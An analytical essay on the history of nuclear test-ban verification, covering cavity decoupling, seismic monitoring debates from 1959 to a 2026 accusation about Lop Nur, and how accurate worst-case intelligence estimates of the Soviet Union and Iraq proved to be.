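The American delegation calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as small as 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest, between 20 and 100 a year.

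This plan assumed that a cheater would test in the ordinary way and hope the monitors mistook the explosion for an earthquake. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion. He wrote that a bootlegger has a great advantage in a contest with the police.

### How a cavity muffles an explosion

Early in 1959, Albert Latter and three colleagues at RAND worked out how a country might hide an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, a method called *decoupling*. A bomb packed tightly into rock melts and crushes the rock around it and pushes the rest permanently outwards, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the energy spreads through the gas inside before it reaches the wall, so the pressure on the rock is much lower. If the pressure is low enough, the rock gives slightly and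 springs back, and most of the energy stays in the cavity as hot, compressed gas. Once the cavity is large enough for the rock to spring back everywhere, making it larger brings no further benefit.

The *decoupling factor*, $D$, measures how well this works. To a distant station, a test of yield $Y$ in a cavity looks like an ordinary test of yield $Y/D$. If $T$ is the smallest ordinary test that the monitors can detect, the largest test a cheater can hide is

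$$Y_{\text{hidden}} = D \times T.$$

Latter's team estimated that $D$ could be as high as 300. The Geneva system was supposed to deal with ordinary tests down to 5 kilotons, so at that value a cheater could hide a test of up to 1,500 kilotons, or a hundred Hiroshima bombs. If $D$ were only 10, the limit would be 50 kilotons. Uncertainty about $D$ mattered more than any likely improvement in the instruments. Making the stations ten times as sensitive would not make up for $D$ turning out to be 300 rather than 10.

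### Ten, 300 or 700

The White House asked a panel of scientists to examine the idea. In March 1959 the panel's chairman, Berkner, reported in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that a cavity could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". The panel had some evidence for a tenfold reduction. In a recent series of American tests, one explosion had produced a signal ten times weaker than another of about the same yield, although nobody had tried to weaken the signal.

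The "or more" came from a theoretical calculation attached to the memo, which gave a factor of about 700. That would let a cheater hide 3,500 kilotons from the Geneva system, though the panel added that the size and cost of the hole would make this very difficult. It also listed problems with the theory. Its members were "entirely ignorant" about how often rock has cracks that would spoil the effect. And according to the theory, a bomb in a cavity would shake the earth about 30 times less than scientists had observed from bombs of the same yield exploding in the open air. The panel called this a paradox and recommended experiments, ending with full-scale nuclear ones.

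Richards and Zavales describe the panel as less pessimistic than Latter. That is true of its headline figure of ten, but this was a minimum rather than a best estimate, and Latter was a panel member who signed the report.

An official who wanted to show that a ban could be checked would have to assume a factor of 300 or 700, the conservative values for that conclusion. The Geneva system failed badly under that assumption. But its failure was weak evidence that nobody could check a ban, because the high values came from an untested theory and the Geneva system was only one possible design. Berkner's panel had already suggested adding unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones.

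James Killian, President Eisenhower's first science adviser, wanted to settle the matter by experiment. *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky* proposed telling the Soviets everything about the "Latter Hole" and inviting them to agree to test explosions. If the factor proved very large, the United States might have to drop the underground part of the ban, but a much smaller factor would give the negotiators a solid basis for designing a monitoring system. Killian doubted that anything short of nuclear tests would convince people.

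A Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group, which included Killian and Latter, wrote in September 1959 that the large hole had introduced "a new kind of uncertainty". The group thought it very unlikely that anyone could prove or disprove the hole's feasibility within a year, and warned that the question might still be open after several years' work. Any ban on underground tests in the meantime would carry some risk.

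The group also noted that digging a huge cavity is a large and unusual operation, which spies or other intelligence sources would be much more likely to notice than an ordinary test. Intelligence alone could not justify an inspection, but the cheater could never be sure what the other side knew. Latter's formula leaves out this risk of discovery because it covers only the seismic signal.

Soviet diplomats were outraged and asked why a country that seriously wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. Late in 1959 Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva. Bethe recalled that the scientists seemed stunned, because the idea implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. After several meetings they accepted the theory but said there was no proof it would work in practice.

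### What the Cowboy explosions showed

By March 1960 American scientists had tested decoupling by setting off chemical explosives in salt cavities, in a series called Project Cowboy. The cavities muffled the explosions. Richards and Zavales report that the results suggested a decoupling factor below 300, but RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* called 300 "still the best estimate".

The two statements can both be right, because RAND compared an explosion in a salt cavity with an ordinary one in tuff, the soft volcanic rock of the Nevada test site. After Cowboy, scientists believed that an ordinary explosion in salt gave a signal about 2.5 times weaker than one in tuff. If RAND relied on this belief, as its wording suggests, a factor of 300 relative to tuff meant a factor of only about 120 relative to salt.

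In December 1961 the United States set off Gnome, an ordinary 3-kiloton nuclear explosion in salt. Its signals were significantly larger than those from a 5-kiloton test in tuff. Salt therefore seemed to strengthen the signal instead of weakening it, so the factor relative to tuff should have been below 120, not above it.

RAND also concluded from Cowboy that if the cavity was too small for the rock to spring back fully, the decoupling factor would fall, "but only gradually". A cheater could then set off 20 kilotons in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed, and the Geneva system would not detect it. This was more worrying than the factor of 300 because it reduced the digging that might give the cheater away. Nobody tested this conclusion with a nuclear explosion for another sixteen years.

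### How much did the idea shape the 1963 treaty?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Doubts about seismic monitoring were an important reason for leaving them out of the ban, and decoupling was only one source of those doubts.

New data on ordinary tests also cast doubt on the Geneva system. In January 1959 American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that the system's limit would be nearer 20 kilotons than 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had estimated that there were 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year worldwide, but a modern estimate is about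 7,500. He had also underestimated the network's ability to detect small events and the strength of the signal a given explosion would produce. All three errors made monitoring look harder, so they compounded one another.

The negotiators spent much of their time on how many suspicious events inspectors could visit on Soviet territory each year. The American demand fell from about twenty to between eight and ten, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. This dispute had little to do with perfectly muffled tests, because inspectors would go only where a seismic signal had raised suspicion. It was more relevant to partly muffled tests, whose signals might be lost among those of hundreds of small earthquakes.

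The American government also kept proposing underground bans after it knew about decoupling. In 1960 it offered to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which it thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Even decoupling that reduced the seismic signal by a factor of ten would have kept a 200-kiloton test under that limit. In 1962 it offered a complete ban. The Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations evidently did not consider decoupling in a large hole a decisive objection.

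Decoupling probably mattered more in Congress. In March 1963 Romney testified that the planned system could detect most tests down to 1 kiloton in granite, but that decoupling could reduce signals by a factor of 200. A complete ban looked unable to win a two-thirds majority in the Senate, even if the two governments could agree on inspections. Better monitoring might not have won over every opponent, though. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made an extensive programme of underground testing a condition of the military's support for the limited treaty.

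Judging an imperfect ban only by the worst a cheater could do under it ignored what would happen without a complete ban. Six countries went on to conduct more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week for thirty years. To evade a complete ban, the Soviet government would have had to dig a new cavity or reuse an old one for every muffled test, whereas without the ban it could test as often as it liked.

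Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted. Seismologists had discovered that underground explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do, relative to the waves that travel through the Earth's deep interior. Comparing the two kinds of waves distinguished explosions from earthquakes far better than looking for the first movement of the ground. The advisers of 1963 could not have counted on this method, because the key research was only just appearing. But they had treated the limits of a very young science as fairly permanent.

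### Two nuclear tests in cavities

The United States carried out the first clear nuclear test of decoupling, Sterling, in 1966. It set off 0.38 kilotons in a Mississippi salt dome, in a cavity left by an earlier, much larger explosion. Computer models had predicted a decoupling factor of about 125, but the actual factor was about 72, so the test looked like an ordinary explosion of a little over 5 tons.

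In 1976 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The cavity was huge, but too small to muffle the explosion fully. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test, and news reports at the time identified it as a decoupled nuclear explosion. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the American government, puts the decoupling factor at 12 to 15. Later models, adjusted to match Sterling, gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir.

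| | Predicted or modelled factor | Observed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling, 0.38 kilotons | 125 | 72 |
| Azgir, 8–10 kilotons | 50–65 | 12–15 |

The Azgir result counts against RAND's second conclusion. In salt, the decoupling factor drops steeply rather than gradually once the explosion is too big for its cavity. A cheater who followed RAND's reasoning and set off 20 kilotons in an existing cavity might well have been caught.

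Two explosions, both in salt, are still very little evidence. Nobody has tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock, where chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons have given decoupling factors of 20 to 40. A third nuclear test, in soft rock in Nevada in 1985, may have been significantly decoupled, but seismologists disagree about how much. The National Research Council finds the lack of data surprising, because people had cited decoupling for fifty years as one of the main obstacles to verifying a ban. American officials never considered the experiments important enough to pay for, except at very small yields.

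### The Senate's rejection in 1999

In 1996 the main nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its monitoring network was to have 170 seismic stations, plus others that detect sound waves or sample the air for radioactive material. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority for ratification.

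Opponents argued that other countries could test in secret while the United States complied. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who had supported earlier arms treaties, said he was not confident that the verification and enforcement provisions would dissuade other nations from testing. Many opponents also thought American weapons would become less reliable without tests. That made cheating seem more dangerous, because a rival that tested even occasionally would gain an advantage as the American arsenal aged.

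The opponents were right that nobody could verify a limit of zero. The National Research Council agrees that outside instruments cannot detect explosions with yields of a few kilograms or less in a suitable container, and that even persistent on-site monitoring might miss them. Hiding them doesn't require a large cavity. The treaty's supporters therefore could not claim that monitors would catch such tests, and had to argue that the tests were not worth much.

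The opponents' case was much weaker on large tests. They commonly cited Sterling's factor of about 70 to claim that a 70-kiloton test could look like a 1-kiloton one and escape the network. The National Research Council calls this "doubly false", because nobody could fully decouple a 70-kiloton explosion and the network would detect a 1-kiloton explosion with confidence.

In 1995, a writer named Turnbull claimed that the Soviet Union had hidden two nuclear explosions in mines. The National Research Council replied that seismic stations had recorded both. This is a good answer for the first, a 2.1-kiloton explosion in 1972 that 47 stations picked up. It is a weaker answer for the second, an explosion of about 0.3 kilotons in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. Seismologists published their analysis of a Norwegian recording of it in 1993, after the New York Times had reported the explosion. The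 recording shows that a station picked up the signal, but not that anyone would have noticed it without being told where to look.

### What could a cheater hide, and would it be worth it?

The National Academies examined the question in 2002 and again in 2012. The first study found that a cheater could not confidently hide an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons from a fully working monitoring network. The second considered what yield a cheater would choose. Monitors usually quote the yield they would detect nine times out of ten. A cheater who tests just below that yield will probably be caught, so a careful one will choose a yield with, say, only a 10 per cent chance of detection, which is about a third as large.

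The National Research Council calculated the following yields for Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, in tons of TNT.

| Seismic stations | Chance of detection | Ordinary test | Decoupled in salt | Decoupled in hard rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 1,600 km | 10% | 6 | 400 | 100–200 |
| Within about 1,600 km | 90% | 20 | 1,600 | 400–900 |
| Distant only | 10% | 40 | 2,500 | 700–1,400 |
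| Distant only | 90% | 90 | 6,200 | 1,700–3,600 |

Nearby stations pick up weaker signals and also record rapid vibrations, which a cavity muffles less. In one calculation, the muffling fell from a factor of 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at ten vibrations a second.

The figures for salt assume that a factor of 70 is possible at any yield, which the evidence from Azgir makes doubtful. Suitable salt is also rare, and none of the Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani test sites has salt that is thick enough. The committee thought intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to hollow out a large cavity in salt. It concluded that a cheater in these regions would have to keep its tests below 1 kiloton to limit the risk of detection to 10 per cent.

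To be cautious, the committee advised monitors to assume that a cavity in hard rock could muffle a test by a factor of 40, but it thought a cheater afraid of being caught should count on a factor of only 10 to 20. With nearby stations and a 10 per cent risk, the monitors should therefore worry about hidden tests of up to 240 tons, while the cheater would dare only 60 to 120 tons. Monitors who plan for 240 tons are probably allowing for larger tests than a careful cheater would try.

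The risk of detection also grows with every test. If each test has an independent 10 per cent chance of being detected, a series of five has a 41 per cent chance of being detected at least once. A state that needed only one test, perhaps to check a repair to an existing warhead, might accept a higher risk than the committee assumed.

Whether a hidden test is worth doing depends on which country does it. Russia and China would be best at hiding tests, and could use small ones to help maintain or modernise their weapons. But the committee thought they would need several tests of more than a kiloton each to deploy new kinds of strategic weapons outside the range of their past designs, and that monitors would probably detect those tests. A country with no experience could build a simple bomb without testing, so a test ban would not stop it. A test would give such a country more confidence in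 its bomb, but it would be worse at hiding the test than Russia or China.

The committee found that nothing a country could gain from secret tests would require the United States to start testing again. That standard is fairly undemanding. The committee itself says that Russian low-yield battlefield weapons could threaten America's allies, and a government in eastern Europe might care about that even if the United States had no need to test. The committee answered that Russia could almost certainly build such weapons from old designs, with or without a treaty.

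The Sterling test proved that decoupling is physically possible. The evidence available by 2012 suggested that a country could plausibly hide decoupled explosions of up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored places, and perhaps a few thousand tons elsewhere. Hidden tests still looked unlikely to bring a major military gain, because the most valuable tests are also the largest. In 1959, decoupling was still a theory, and the negotiators had very little information about how large a hidden test could be or how much military value it would have.

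### A tremor near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had used decoupling to hide the explosion. Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station more than 700 kilometres away in Kazakhstan had recorded an "explosion" of magnitude 2.75. According to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*, Yeaw said the signal did not fit an earthquake or mining, and that he had also relied on other data. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and accused the United States of looking for a pretext to resume its own tests.

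The station belongs to the test-ban treaty's monitoring network. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, first said it had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February Floyd (2026) added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, sets out both statements. The two statements are consistent, because a station can record a tremor without anyone being able to tell what caused it. Floyd said the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that these events were far below that level.

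The two locations Floyd gave are about 60 kilometres apart. If they are accurate, one explosion did not cause both events. But the source of a signal this weak is hard to locate, so the distance may be little evidence against a single explosion.

Independent seismologists have been cautious. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, told American public radio that the ratios of the different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak, came from a single station, and could still have been natural. "We can't really confirm or deny whether a nuclear test took place," he said (Connecticut Public, 2026). Another seismologist, Steven Gibbons, pointed out that a signal had arrived from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one the officials called an explosion. As of February, he had not published a conclusion, according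 to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, which quoted his analysis.

If the event was an explosion, its size depends heavily on whether China muffled it. For ordinary explosions in hard rock, the National Research Council relates the magnitude $m$ to the yield $Y$ in kilotons by

$$m = 4.45 + \log_{10} Y$$

where seismic waves travel well, and replaces 4.45 with 4.05 where they travel badly. A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to between 20 and 50 tons. With a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, the yield would be between 400 and 2,000 tons. So the same record fits a small earthquake, a 20-ton explosion or a 2-kiloton nuclear test.

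A weak signal can neither refute nor confirm the accusation, because a muffled test and a small earthquake should both produce one. A strong signal would have been evidence against a well-muffled test. The ratios that Dando mentioned are more useful because they differ between explosions and earthquakes.

Suppose, for illustration, that weak recordings show explosion-like ratios for 80 per cent of explosions and 10 per cent of earthquakes. Seeing such ratios should then multiply the odds of an explosion by eight. An analyst who began by thinking an explosion and an earthquake equally likely would become 89 per cent sure it was an explosion. One who began with odds of 1 to 20 for an explosion would reach only 29 per cent. They could agree about every measurement and still disagree about China, mostly because they started with different beliefs. American officials may have better reasons for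 their starting point, such as the additional data Yeaw mentioned, but outsiders cannot check evidence that the government has not released.

A muffled test requires a large cavity, and people or satellites may notice the digging. Radioactive gas can also leak through cracks in hard rock, and the treaty's network includes stations that can detect it. Finding no sign of digging or gas would make a test less likely. A determined believer could always answer that China had concealed the digging and sealed the rock, but each added assumption would make the accusation less probable.

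The dispute continued through the year. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September Wall Street Journal report that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal, amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment focused especially on detecting decoupled explosions. Researchers measured ground movement, sound, electromagnetic signals and the spread of tracer gases, and will use the data to check their models.

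The explosion belongs to a series that compares ordinary, partly decoupled and fully decoupled chemical explosions. The first large one, in October 2023, used 16.3 tonnes of explosive, and Los Alamos National Laboratory lists another for 2027. Berkner's panel asked for experiments like these in 1959, as did the National Research Council in 2012. The experiments should narrow the range of plausible decoupling factors and may reveal signals that a cavity does not hide. But chemical explosives release their energy less densely than a nuclear bomb does, so it will remain somewhat uncertain how far the results apply to nuclear tests.

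Better models could show that one explanation of the 2020 recording is more likely than another, but the analysis would still rest on a clear record from only one station. If there was a test, inspectors who drilled in the right place at Lop Nur might still find long-lived radioactive debris. But the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

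## How accurate have worst-case estimates of other states been?

Nobody outside China can yet check what happened at Lop Nur in 2020, but historians can check many older estimates of what a rival was building or hiding, because satellites, defectors, archives or an occupying army later revealed the facts. American estimates of the Soviet Union and Iraq are among the best documented, and include very large overestimates and serious underestimates.

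### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s American intelligence agencies had to forecast Soviet forces years ahead, with very little information. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff's retrospective for the CIA, describes how the agencies hedged towards the most plausible bad case. They reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only make the country over-insure.

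From 1955 to 1957, US intelligence estimates projected a huge Soviet fleet of heavy bombers, which caused public alarm about a "bomber gap". The alarm faded by 1958, after the CIA had studied Soviet aircraft factories with the help of photographs from U-2 spy planes. By then the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and Americans were worrying about a "missile gap" instead.

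| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers (forecasts of 1955–57) | 700–800 | At most 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| Refuelling tankers by 1959 (forecast of 1954) | 850 | About 70 |
| ICBMs in mid-1961 (forecast of 1957) | Up to 500 | 4 |
| ICBMs in mid-1964 (forecast of June 1961) | Up to 400 | 209 |
| Launchers for shorter-range missiles (forecasts of 1960) | 250 | 709 by 1964 |

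US Air Force intelligence made even higher forecasts. In June 1961 it expected the Soviets to have up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a number they did not reach until 1971. It misread a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959, believing that the tests had stopped because the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems, and satellite photographs in 1961 showed that they were right. The Soviets had put only a handful into service while they waited for a better model.

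The table's last row shows the opposite error. The agencies expected about 700 medium bombers, but the Soviets had more than twice that number by 1960. Garthoff attributes these mistakes to *mirror-imaging*, or assuming that a rival has one's own priorities. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans, but Soviet planners also had to think about nearby NATO forces. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) adds that Russia had no comparable tradition of long-range aviation. The same estimate could therefore overstate the threat to the United States and understate the threat to Western Europe.

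### The underestimates of the 1960s

After the missile gap turned out to be imaginary, American officials spent a decade forecasting too few Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, collected 51 predictions from the annual statements in which US defence secretaries justified their programmes. Each gave a range for the number of missiles or bombers the Soviets would have by a certain date. Wohlstetter found that the actual number exceeded the middle of the range in 49 cases and the high figure in 42.

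On average, the middle forecast for ICBMs was two-thirds of the true number. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because the totals included launchers that the Soviets had already built or begun. The Soviets went on to add about three times as many new launchers as in the middle forecast.

The secret intelligence estimates were no better. In 1964 the agencies expected between 400 and 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force expected no more than 900. The forecasters had assumed that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would be enough. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had decided to build more than 1,000.

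These 51 predictions are not independent, because the secretaries forecast the same four kinds of weapon year after year on similar assumptions. They also start just after the missile gap. Wohlstetter's figures are still enough to refute the popular belief he was attacking, that Americans always exaggerated. He did not claim that they always underestimated. In 1979 a former assistant to President Eisenhower replied in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet threat had very rarely turned out worse than the "worst case", but conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the ICBM build-up for several years.

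### Team B

By the mid-1970s some conservatives thought the CIA was still too complacent, and the forecasts of the 1960s gave them good reason to be suspicious. In 1976 the agency's director, George Bush, let a group of outsiders known as Team B write a rival estimate from the same secret data. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group.

Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It predicted a mobile missile defence that never appeared. It also described a relentless military build-up, unslowed by the needs of the civilian economy, when Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending.

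Team B's strangest argument was about detecting submarines by means other than sound. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets had developed a system that could do this. Team B considered the lack of evidence ominous and suggested that the Soviets might already have such a system in service.

It also thought Soviet missiles were accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their underground silos. This fear of a "window of vulnerability" became a major political issue. Podvig (2008) checked the claim against Soviet records in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. American intelligence estimated that half the warheads from the improved missiles the Soviets began testing in 1977 would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners, working from their own flight tests, put the distance at 350 to 400 metres.

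That difference has a large effect. In the standard model, if a fraction $S$ of the silos survives an attack, and the miss distance is really $k$ times larger, the surviving fraction becomes

$$S^{1/k^2}.$$

In 1981 American intelligence agencies estimated that an attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 per cent of America's Minuteman missiles. If 20 per cent of the missiles would survive at a miss distance of 250 metres, 49 per cent would survive at 375 metres. According to Podvig's own reconstruction, which also uses Soviet data on the warheads' power, in 1991 the Soviet force barely had the capability that the agencies had attributed to it in 1981.

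Team B was probably not the main cause of this error. After its report, official estimates of the older missiles' miss distance fell from 470 metres to about 400, a change Podvig does not consider significant in itself. Garthoff blames the later, larger error on Soviet flight tests that seemed to go better than expected.

### How a safe figure becomes the likely one

An estimate can be too high as a forecast and still be sensible for planning. Suppose that having one interceptor too few would do a country nine times as much harm as having one too many. The country should then plan for the number of enemy missiles that has only a one-in-ten chance of being too low. If the analysts have judged the odds correctly, that figure will be too high nine times in ten, so it is misleading when somebody quotes it as the likely number.

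According to Garthoff, nobody directly asked whether American policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging their estimates. Readers could not tell how much of an estimate rested on evidence and how much was added caution. If military planners then added a margin of their own, the caution compounded, as in the inspection bill example.

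Officials could also remove reassuring judgments from an estimate before it was issued. A 1969 draft stated that the Soviets could not expect to gain the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird objected through an aide, and the CIA's director removed the sentence. The State Department's analysts put it back as a dissent.

This explains some of the exaggerations, but it can't explain the forecasts of the 1960s. A safe planning figure should rarely be too low, but the defence secretaries' high figures were too low 42 times out of 51. By contrast, in every year from 1978 to 1985, even the low end of the agencies' forecast exceeded the number of long-range warheads the Soviets deployed.

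### Do worst-case estimates feed arms races?

If each side arms against an exaggerated threat, both may end up with more weapons but no more safety. The best example is the American decision to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target (MIRV). In the 1960s American officials saw new Soviet radars and interceptor sites and feared a nationwide missile defence. Intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 interceptor launchers. The United States intended MIRVs to overwhelm such a defence.

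One large Soviet network turned out to be for shooting down aircraft, and the Soviets slowed work on the missile defence around Moscow. The United States deployed MIRVs in 1970 anyway. The Soviets followed a few years later. Their new warheads helped create the fear about American silos, which helped justify new American missiles. But the Pentagon's head of research had suggested in 1968 that MIRVs could also attack Soviet missiles, so the United States might have built them even with an accurate estimate of Soviet defences.

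Wohlstetter replied that an exaggerated threat may discourage spending. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, argued against a large missile defence mainly on the grounds that the Soviets could easily overwhelm it. Wohlstetter also noted that American spending on strategic forces had been falling since about 1961. That decline is good evidence against an endless spiral in budgets, but it doesn't rule out a race in warheads. Garthoff says the United States stopped adding missiles and bombers in 1967 because MIRVs were a more effective way to increase its lead.

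Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, recounts a different reply by his grandfather, a former Pentagon official. Without disputing Wohlstetter's numbers, the elder Warnke compared the superpowers to "apes on a treadmill". He argued that neither could gain from being ahead, so the United States should pause some programmes and see whether the Soviets did the same.

Soviet officials later gave evidence for both sides of this argument. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains interviews in which former officials said that arms factories had delivered more weapons than the armed forces requested. That suggests the Soviet build-up had domestic causes, though Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the interviews, was not entirely persuaded. But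 virtually all of the officials also said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. One reason was their own worst-case estimate that American missiles must be meant for a surprise attack, because the silos looked poorly protected and stood close together.

So exaggerated estimates probably encouraged some weapons programmes, though it is unlikely that every exaggeration produced a larger response. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" was misleading, but still described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's arms programmes.

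### Iraq: one programme missed, another imagined

In November 1990 American intelligence judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected the formal, coordinated programme that Iraq in fact had. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government had hidden its nuclear work and tried several ways to enrich uranium. When it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. International inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared sites and had missed all this. The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes two historians who think Iraq would probably have obtained nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

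After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council required it to disarm before economic sanctions could be lifted. The Arms Control Association notes that the Council put the burden of proof on Iraq. The Iraqi government decided to declare only what it thought the inspectors already knew about. It secretly destroyed most of the rest that year, along with the records that could have proved this.

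Inspectors kept finding things Iraq had not declared. In 1991 they confronted officials with evidence of a planned centrifuge plant and of a site for designing nuclear weapons. Iraq then allowed them to demolish the design site's buildings. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began to talk. Iraq hurriedly put boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. It also admitted that it had filled missile warheads with biological agents in 1990.

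The CIA later concluded that the henhouse disclosures were a genuine, if clumsy, attempt to come clean, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, they convinced Western analysts that Iraq was an expert deceiver. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies summarized the weapons and programs they believed Iraq had. After the invasion of 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for them. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a US presidential commission, compares the agencies' estimate with the group's findings.

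| | Estimate of October 2002 | What the Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Programme restarted, with a weapon probable by 2010 | No attempt to restart after 1991 |
| Biological | Weapons and mobile factories | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Production renewed, probably with a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes | No substantial stockpile and no credible sign of new production |
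| Missiles | Ranges above the UN limit | Ranges above the UN limit |

Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggests that before 2002 the agencies were roughly right about Iraq's nuclear weapons and missiles, though they already overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. In 1997, for example, they reported no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

### How finding nothing became evidence

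The commission considers the analysts' first guess, that Iraq had banned weapons, reasonable because Iraq had used chemical weapons, had lied to inspectors, and could not account for its old stocks. Over time, however, analysts began to treat this guess as a presumption and to demand proof that Iraq did not have such weapons.

Analysts also explained away evidence against their view. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets it had declared in 1996. Analysts called Iraq's explanation a cover story. They were much less sceptical of an informant code-named Curveball, who made up the story about mobile biological factories and told them what they already believed.

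A little arithmetic shows what an assumption of skilled deception can justify. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, which means odds of 4 to 1. Let $d$ be the chance that inspectors would find the weapons if they existed. When the inspectors find nothing,

$$\text{new odds} = 4 \times (1-d).$$

If $d$ is 0.7, the probability of hidden weapons falls to 55 per cent. If Iraq hides things so well that $d$ is only 0.1, the probability falls to 78 per cent. If Iraq is a perfect deceiver, $d$ is zero and the probability stays at 80 per cent. So an analyst who assumes an expert deceiver can fairly say that an empty search proves little. Team B had treated the missing submarine detector as a reason to be *more* suspicious, but no value of $d$ justifies treating an empty search that way.

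A government that had destroyed its weapons would normally be able to document it, so Iraq's failure to do so was evidence that it still had them. But analysts were wrong to neglect the possibility that Iraq had destroyed the records along with the weapons. A 2006 CIA review blamed analysts for not looking at events through "an Iraqi prism", according to the National Security Archive (2012).

### Why Saddam obstructed the inspectors

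After 2003, many people thought Saddam had wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to believe he still had the weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on recordings of his meetings, finds no new support for this. In 1998, a week before the inspectors left, he told his advisers that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

The recordings suggest that Saddam expected punishment whatever he did. In the early 1990s, his government feared that each admission would give the United States a new reason to attack or to keep the sanctions. He later concluded that the sanctions would never end, and told advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He had some reason to think so, since the US Secretary of State rejected the view in 1997 that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons, and the United States made removing him its official policy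 in 1998.

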